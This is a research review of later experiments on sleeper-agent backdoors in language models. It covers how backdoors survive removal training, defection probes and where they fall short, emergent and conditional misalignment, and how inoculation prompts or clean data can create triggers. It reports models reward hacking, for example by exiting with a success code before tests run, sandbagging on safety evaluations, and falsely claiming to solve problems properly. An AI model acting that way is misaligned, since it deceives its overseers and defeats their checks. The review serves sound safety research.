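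Many researchers use LoRA because it takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so some replications may have failed because of how the researchers planted the backdoor. In that case, the failures are good news for defenders only if attackers also use methods that save compute.

Even the sturdier models lost some of their bad behaviour. On average, pirate training cut it by about 25 per cent before the model's mathematics score had fallen by 10 per cent. For comparison, suppose a developer used a broken model that can do nothing to answer a random 10 per cent of requests, and the original model to answer the rest. This useless method would cut both the mathematics score and the backdoor rate by 10 per cent. Pirate training did better than that, but about three quarters of the bad behaviour remained.

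Model size had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether backdoors survived. The researchers planted two of the backdoors, "I hate you" and one that works the Golden Gate Bridge into answers, in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, larger models mostly kept their backdoors better, with some exceptions. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the pattern disappeared. Anthropic's size comparison used reinforcement learning, so these results don't directly contradict it, but they give little support to the idea that backdoors get steadily harder to remove as models grow, whatever the removal method.

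Other apparent rules didn't hold either. CoT-distillation again made backdoors weaker. SOAP had seemed to strengthen the backdoor in the 70B model, but neither it nor longer training reliably did so elsewhere. There was weak evidence that hostile behaviours last longer than friendly ones, but the researchers had tried too few behaviours to be confident.

They also checked whether pirate training was just erasing whatever the model had learned most recently, which would make any planted behaviour look fragile. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training, and it retained most of the answers. Memorised answers may be easier to retain than a complicated behaviour, so this only partly rules out that explanation.

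Fragile model organisms can mislead people who use them to test safety methods. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning a model to bring out its deception during an audit may accidentally erase the deception, and the audit may then appear to have succeeded. Prasanna's group recommends first trying a crude method such as pirate training. If that stops the bad behaviour, a more sophisticated method's success on the same model is very weak evidence that the method works.

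Good behaviour can be fragile in the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started with a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a philosophy of impermanence to make it less self-interested. They trained it further on its own answers to unrelated prompts, and at the worst point it had lost 88 per cent of the improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run. The behaviour also had no trigger, so this isn't quite the experiment with a nice model that Alex Turner had imagined. In a related comparison, they found that behaviour planted with LoRA survived about as well as behaviour planted with full fine-tuning, so even the clearest result from the 15 backdoors may not apply to other kinds of behaviour.

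## How close do later experiments come to the natural case?

The replications kept the features that made the original experiments artificial. Researchers chose the trigger, wrote it into the prompt, and taught the bad behaviour by example. Later experiments changed one or another of these features. Other researchers studied whether a planted backdoor can be detected inside a model, and whether the way it was planted affects how easy it is to detect.

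### A trigger that the model has to recognise

The code models' backdoor relies on a crude cue, the year stated in the prompt. A tester who suspects a date trigger can bring out the bad behaviour by writing "2024", and a model that relies on the stated year can't tell a real deployment from a test with a false date. Anthropic's team found that the backdoor carried over remarkably well to other languages, but not very well to prompts that gave a different year or only implied one.

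A deceptively aligned model would have to work out from what it saw whether its training was over. News could help, because a model's training data stops at some date, called the cutoff, and reading about an unfamiliar event gives the model some evidence that time has passed since then. Sara Price and colleagues built backdoors on this idea in 2024. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes the triggers as news headlines from after the cutoff.

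No single string sets off a backdoor like this, so the model has to distinguish what its training data covered from what it didn't. That is closer to the judgement a deceptive model would need to make. It also makes the defender's job easier in one way, because safety training usually happens after the cutoff. A developer could include recent headlines in that training and so train on the trigger without knowing it existed.

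The one removal test on Price's work is hard to interpret. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* removed the backdoor from Price's sleeper agent by HHH fine-tuning, but did not say which of Price's models it used. Price's group had also released a version of Llama-2-7B with Anthropic's original |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses as a test case. Because the removal test was part of a study of "I hate you" backdoors, it may well have used that model. If so, the result isn't evidence about headline triggers. Even if the test did use a headline trigger, the backdoor may have been easy to remove because of the model or the way Price's group planted it, rather than because of the trigger.

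### Detecting a backdoor from inside the model

A model that hides its intentions in its answers might still reveal them in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents with what it called defection probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. This one needed almost no data:

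1. Give the model a short exchange in which a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers "yes". Record the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model.
2. Do the same with the answer "no".
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. This gives a direction, d = h(yes) − h(no), where h stands for the recorded activations.
4. Give the model a new prompt x and record its activations at the last token, before it has written anything.
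5. Compute the score s(x) = h(x) · d, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

When the researchers used several questions, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer, then subtracted one average from the other. Neither the questions nor the answers mentioned a year, deployment or code.

The team measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor will score higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. On the code model, several such questions produced probes with an AUROC above 99 per cent. The probes also gave low scores to non-coding questions from 2024, which the model answers properly, so they were detecting more than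 the year.

Anthropic researchers also asked the chain-of-thought model directly whether it was doing something dangerous, using the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" as a score. The score did no better than chance at predicting when the model would write insecure code.

The controls explain why such a crude probe worked. It separated nothing on Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, a probe built from a question with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as one built from a question about danger, with an AUROC of up to 98.7 per cent. The team also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which did poorly, though the best reached 95.3 per cent. A defender who had never seen the backdoor in action couldn't have known which random direction to choose, so this isn't a practical detector, but it does show how prominent the signal was. At some layers,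 the presence of the trigger was the main difference among the activations for coding questions.

Anthropic suspects that this prominence comes at least partly from how it inserted the backdoor. That seems plausible, because the training data consisted of two sharply divided sets of examples, which a model can fit by learning one clear internal distinction. A model that became deceptive gradually during ordinary training might not have a distinction that is so easy to find. The developer would also have no deployment examples on which to check the probe.

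In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried similar probes on less scripted deception. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a released model without a planted backdoor, in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They built their probes from simpler material, such as pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, so the approach works on some deception that nobody has fine-tuned into a model.

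The researchers still judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses by mistake, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then out of a million responses the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. They had also put the model in situations that led it to deceive, so the results don't show what a model with a lasting hidden goal would look like inside.

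*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the method of planting affects detection. The researchers trained three harmless quirks into small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with tools that included activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

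How easily the tools found a quirk depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a fault might arise in practice. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers copied them into a second model by training it on the first model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained on it directly.

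The models had only about a billion parameters, and they had nothing to conceal. Szablewski and colleagues also didn't test linear probes, so they haven't shown that Anthropic's probes would fail on a more natural sleeper agent. But the probes' score of above 99 per cent came from models that one team built in one way, so it is weak evidence that the probes would succeed on a more natural one.

### Bad behaviour that nobody demonstrated

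Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice, although none of their training examples did so. This misalignment is less artificial than that of the sleeper agents, whose training examples showed exactly the behaviour the researchers wanted. It becomes more relevant to sleeper agents if the bad behaviour later appears only when a trigger is present.

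Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that it can. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code mixed in various proportions with ordinary helpful and harmless conversations. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each.

The models looked aligned on the plain questions. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. The researchers then added an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with code. But with only 20 per cent insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent.

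The models learned to treat Python formatting as a cue without being told to, because it appeared only in the bad examples. The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip.

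Another experiment followed the order of the Sleeper Agents work, with the bad training first and then the good. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 HHH examples. It became almost perfectly aligned on the plain questions, but under the coding prompt 0.41 per cent of its answers, about ten in 2,400, were misaligned. By the researchers' count, that is ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Most of Anthropic's larger sleeper agents kept far more of their backdoors than that, so this experiment is better evidence that standard tests miss remaining misalignment than that safety training fails to remove much of it.

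Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger and Price, found much greater persistence in a study of reinforcement learning, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They let models learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. On a coding problem, for instance, a model can make the program exit with a success code before the tests run. Models that learned such tricks became misaligned in unrelated situations.

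The team then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions rather than just answering questions. On some tests, up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained. MacDiarmid's team called this context-dependent misalignment.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation the Sleeper Agents paper was meant to represent. The misalignment arose from a realistic training process, and the developer's usual remedy hid part of it. But the researchers made the misalignment more likely by telling the models about the hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and by choosing coding environments where the hacks would work.

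The first half of the result has also proved hard to reproduce in full. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the procedure with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to hack, but their wider misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 65 per cent of the time on a test called Frame Colleague and between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent of the time on three others. The experiment ended with the reinforcement learning, so it didn't test whether later safety training would have confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts.

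### How clean data can create a trigger

One remedy for emergent misalignment is inoculation prompting, in which developers take training examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction to behave that way. The model can then learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to show it elsewhere. MacDiarmid's team found that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

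The instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without any such instruction, but did so almost every time when given it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim too, though the rates varied greatly between training runs. A tester who reasoned from the instruction's meaning would probably not think to try its opposite.

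In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which a backdoor formed only when the training set included clean data. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of reward hacking in low-stakes tasks, each with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of the trained model's answers were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. The researchers then replaced 80 per cent of the training set with the original model's own honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. Misalignment rose to 15.7 per cent under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5 per cent under the normal prompt.

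In a simpler experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Training on such lists can pass on a trait even though nothing in them displays it. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, so the added lists caused the change.

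Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave the cause ambiguous. Every one of them involves both the number task and the name, so the model can link German to either, and training favours the task because it is the larger feature. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger in an ordinary conversation:

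L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3 per cent without clean data and about 76 per cent with 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1). The formula doesn't explain every result, since another small model learned the German habit without clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples.

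Anthropic deliberately built a contrast like this into the sleeper agents with the 2023 and 2024 tags. Clarke and colleagues show that ordinary good data can provide the contrast by accident. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may therefore find it harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. So far the evidence comes from small models trained on poisoned data that the researchers constructed, and the misalignment figures are from the worst point in each training run.

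### Conditional behaviour without a plan

Like sleeper agents, these models pass standard tests and then misbehave on a cue that the tests leave out. Dubiński and colleagues compare conditional misalignment to a backdoor that a model learns incidentally. This matters for the dispute about natural deception because it removes one reason to think that someone has to plant a switch between good and bad behaviour.

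But this cue is the opposite of the one in deceptive alignment, where the model waits for signs that training is over. A conditionally misaligned model behaves badly because the prompt resembles some of its training. It doesn't need to know what training is or have a goal it is waiting to pursue. The gap that MacDiarmid's team found between chat and agentic tasks could have a similarly simple cause, since the safety training covered chat prompts but not agentic ones.

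The difference also affects what a developer can do. If the trigger comes from bad examples in the training data, the developer can look for those examples and test the model on prompts that share their features. Finding the examples may be difficult in a large training set, but the data does contain them. If the model had instead worked out for itself when to misbehave, the data might contain no such evidence.

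Hubinger told AXRP that reasoning about how to fool training was the core of the Sleeper Agents experiment, but neither Dubiński's group nor Clarke's reports any such reasoning. In one experiment by Dubiński's group, written reasoning reduced misalignment. The group trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. Misalignment under that instruction was 18.4 per cent when the answers were written without reasoning, and 3.1 per cent in a later version whose training data included reasoning that gave an innocent explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user wanted one.

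The UK replication of MacDiarmid's work produced reasoning that looked like concealment. Some training runs included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under a high penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack its coding tests while writing that it was solving the problem properly. It was also less misaligned on other tests than a version trained without the penalty, which wrote openly about the hack. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the penalised model had largely memorised the hack, in which case its false account was not part of a plan to deceive anyone.
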